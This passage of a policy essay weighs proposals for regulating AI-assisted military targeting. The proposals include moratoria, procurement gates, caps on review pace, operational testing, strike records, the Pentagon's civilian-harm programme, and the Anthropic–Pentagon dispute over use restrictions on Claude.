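- all systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use and effects.

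The condition on data would cover surveillance, and the condition on speed and scale would cover the pace of strikes. Human approval and explanations do little to address these harms.

One objection to the moratorium is that an army that gives up the software while its enemy keeps it may lose more soldiers, or lose the war. It might also lose tools that could protect civilians. The moratorium's wording seems to allow some of these tools. If analysts found a target themselves and then used software to look for people nearby, the software would not be the basis for choosing the target. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose software marks one vehicle in ten hours of video and an analyst then studies that vehicle for an hour. Her study might be the basis for the attack, but she would never have looked at the vehicle without the software.

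A moratorium with these conditions might also never end, because states disagree about what meaningful human control requires. Supporters may think this is fair, since armies would have to show that their software meets the conditions. The United States has moved the other way by ordering every branch of its forces to adopt Maven.

### Criteria based on what a system does

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to rules that depend on labels such as "human-in-the-loop" or "fully autonomous". A drone can switch between such modes, as the Patriot missile system can, and software that only advises can still influence a lethal decision.

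One proposal is to apply stricter oversight to any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the learned part must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. The table applies these criteria to systems from earlier examples.

| System | Needs machine learning? | Contributes to decisions on lethal force? | Stricter oversight? |
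|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model that forecasts engine repairs | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy drone | No | Yes | No |
| Neural network that nominates the bakery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points rule that nominates the bakery | No | Yes | No |

The criteria would cover Maven and Lavender, which the Geneva texts exclude. But the bakery's customers die whether a neural network or a points rule nominates the building. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could reply that existing procedures suit simple rules because engineers can check them line by line. Engineers can check the rule that way, but not an outdated database that feeds it. People may also disagree about which systems contain AI. Human Rights Watch lists the Harpy among weapons that use AI in critical functions, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat it as a conventional weapon with simple tracking.

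For systems that meet the criteria, they propose a voluntary international consortium to set testing standards, including minimum performance when surroundings change and reports of faults that appear only after deployment. They put performance in realistic conditions ahead of interpretability, which they consider poorly standardised for complex models. They would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to human soldiers, which would reduce some risks of escalation.

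The consortium's weakness is that each government would test its own weapons against voluntary standards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that standards can change as the technology does, while a treaty is rigid, and that governments could take part without revealing sensitive details. They also suggest that the consortium could verify compliance, but it is hard to see how it could do so without some of those details.

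### Gates in procurement

An army can demand evidence before it buys or fields a system, when rejecting it is still fairly cheap. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software demands such evidence. They traced a hypothetical program, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, through the planning documents the process requires. They rated guidance "explicit" if it gave direct instructions, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

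Lugo and Davis rated only testing "explicit". They rated data, traceability, later updates and human oversight "partial". Testing earned its rating because supplementary guidance on AI fills gaps in the main rules, so a team that overlooks the supplement may test the model as if it were ordinary software. For oversight, the Pentagon has principles about accountability and intended use, but no standard criteria for meeting them and no review at which a program must show that it does. A team could therefore promise that a person will approve every target without showing that the person will have time to check them.

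They also followed an invented flight-planning program through the same process and found the guidance generally adequate, which suggests that the gaps are specific to learned models. For example, the rules don't clearly require a record that links each release to its training data and model version. Without one, a team may not be able to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a compromised model or a flaw in the code.

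Lugo and Davis recommend an AI-specific version of the process and more specific requirements in the existing documents. A gate for human oversight could require ordinary operators to catch an agreed share of deliberately wrong target nominations before the program continued. This would address mistaken strikes, while better records of data and models would help against tampering.

The Pentagon created this process to deliver software faster, and Hegseth considers delay more dangerous than imperfect systems. Lugo and Davis reply in effect that programs already must write these documents, so mainly their content would change. Their evidence is limited because one person assigned all the ratings and the program was imaginary. They also note that the Pentagon increasingly buys generative AI through large commercial licences, and a gate built for custom software might not cover those purchases.

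A check at purchase also can't cover later changes to a model. Directive 3000.09 calls for review after model updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive doesn't define which updates are substantial enough to require review.

### Checks on old data

The strike on Minab suggests a rule against approving targets based on old observations. American forces could enforce one through "target vetting", an existing procedure that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is optional. It is unclear whether anyone used it before the attack on Iran. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

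The Pentagon could make vetting compulsory, set a maximum age for the last observation of a site and require a source outside the targeting database. These measures would address mistaken strikes like the one that destroyed the school. The age limit would not delay a strike on a rocket launcher that a drone is watching, because the last observation would be seconds old. This answers the objection commanders might raise, that some targets vanish within minutes. The limit would mostly delay attacks on buildings, which do not move, though the people or weapons inside could leave or be moved in the meantime.

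### A pace that reviewers can sustain

Armed forces often present speed as the main benefit of AI. Human Rights Watch describes a 2025 British trial in Estonia of ASGARD, a digital targeting system that its promoters said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If properly reviewing each decision takes half an hour, 500 people would have to work at once to keep up.

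An army could instead limit planned strikes to the number its reviewers can check. At 30 minutes per nomination, twenty reviewers working eight hours each can check 320 a day, or 160 if two people check each one independently. The commander could not approve more until she had more reviewers or tests showed that a shorter review caught as many errors.

A unit under rocket fire that has used up today's reviews can't wait until tomorrow to respond. Human Rights Watch accepts that the precautions an attacker can feasibly take depend on the circumstances, but argues that an army should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. A cap could likewise exempt defence against an attack in progress but cover a bombing campaign whose date the army chose.

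This would reduce mistaken strikes, but it would slow a campaign only until the army hired more reviewers.

### Testing under operational conditions

A system can pass its tests and still fail where an army uses it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many landscapes may still perform worse in the tropics if engineers test and adjust it only in Europe. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts like western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. Earlier reports said Maven's training data contained too many deserts, so a unit can't assume that software that worked in one desert will work in another.

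Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common testing practices and to finish testing a system before they field it. This would address mistaken strikes, and some excessive harm if the tests covered estimates of civilian deaths. The best-known objection comes from Cukor, who defended sending early versions of Maven to war on the grounds that engineers can't recreate every condition of combat. Human Rights Watch concedes that tests give only a partial picture, but says armies can't use real people as test subjects, and that withdrawing a bad system after it has caused harm is not enough.

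An army can run new software on live footage while analysts work without seeing its output, then compare the results. Engineers would learn how the software performs in real smoke and dust and against camouflage, and nobody would die because of its mistakes. A commander at war may resist a trial because the army would gain no speed from the software during it.

### Records of AI use

Investigators can't find out which software errors kill civilians unless they know when software was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets, and US forces reportedly used Maven for that operation.

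Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson for US Central Command first said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. If the military can't tell which targets Maven helped to find, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that AI wasn't involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

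A useful record would name the system and version, preserve what it proposed and show who relied on it. An entry recording only that AI was used would soon apply to nearly every strike. Such records seem feasible, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. The information in that notice would have to stay with the target all the way to the strike file.

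Human Rights Watch supports audits, reviews after operations and disclosure of how armies use AI. Armed forces can object that disclosing detailed records would help an enemy deceive the software. They could show those records only to inspectors and courts, and publish just the number of strikes and civilian deaths involving each type of system.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Records of civilian harm do little good unless someone is assigned to use them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives by February 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes. Parts of the department then stopped funding a platform for data on civilian harm, ended meetings of the steering committee, and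 lost or reassigned many of the staff working on the plan. As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals.

By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and disagreed that a plan was needed.

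Critics think the inspector general was too mild. Just Security argues that the report shows the Pentagon is violating its policy and federal law. In May, The Intercept (2026) quoted the former chief of harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence calling the report a "whitewash". The Intercept (2026) also reported that in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers accused the administration of defunding and impeding civilian protection, "potentially in violation of federal law".

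Restoring the programme would help investigators trace unaccountable harm and help planners avoid repeating mistakes. Joint Staff and combatant command officials told the inspector general that eliminating it increases the risk to missions and to American personnel, which is a reason to keep it even if it takes staff away from fighting. Money alone wouldn't be enough, because the programme was late before the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were primarily responsible for each action.

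### Limits set by suppliers

A company can also refuse to let a military use its product for certain purposes. According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that the company allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks collapsed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

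Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions and says Anthropic's exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas" (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The Pentagon says private companies should not constrain military action. Government lawyers add that the restrictions could create uncertainty about permitted uses and might disable military systems during operations.

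The Pentagon has good reason to choose another supplier, because voters can't remove a company's executives and a commander needs to know beforehand what her software will refuse to do. But these concerns don't by themselves justify a designation that also stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. In March, the California judge Rita Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August, she struck down one designation as illegal, but her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

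A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but ruled that the law applies according to what a company does, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department considered authorised. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

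Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse predicted that the full court would take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Also on 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This conflicts with the petition, in which only two restrictions remained. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary terms rather than its final offer.

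Anthropic's limit would address mistaken strikes and unaccountable harm from autonomous weapons that run on Claude, but an army can buy a different model. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon soon after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and xAI agreed to let it use Grok in classified systems, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon has since credited Grok with helping to carry out 2,000 strikes on Iran in 96 hours (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*). A supplier's refusal therefore protects civilians only if its competitors also refuse or have much worse models.

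The limit also doesn't cover most decision support. Klare dates Claude's integration into Maven to late 2024, and American forces kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the talks failed. The two restrictions in the petition would still allow Claude to rank hundreds of targets a day for a person to approve, however briefly the person looked at each. A supplier could go further and require its customers to keep records or cap the number of nominations per reviewer. But to enforce such terms, it would need to know how armies use its model on classified networks, which they have strong reasons not to disclose.
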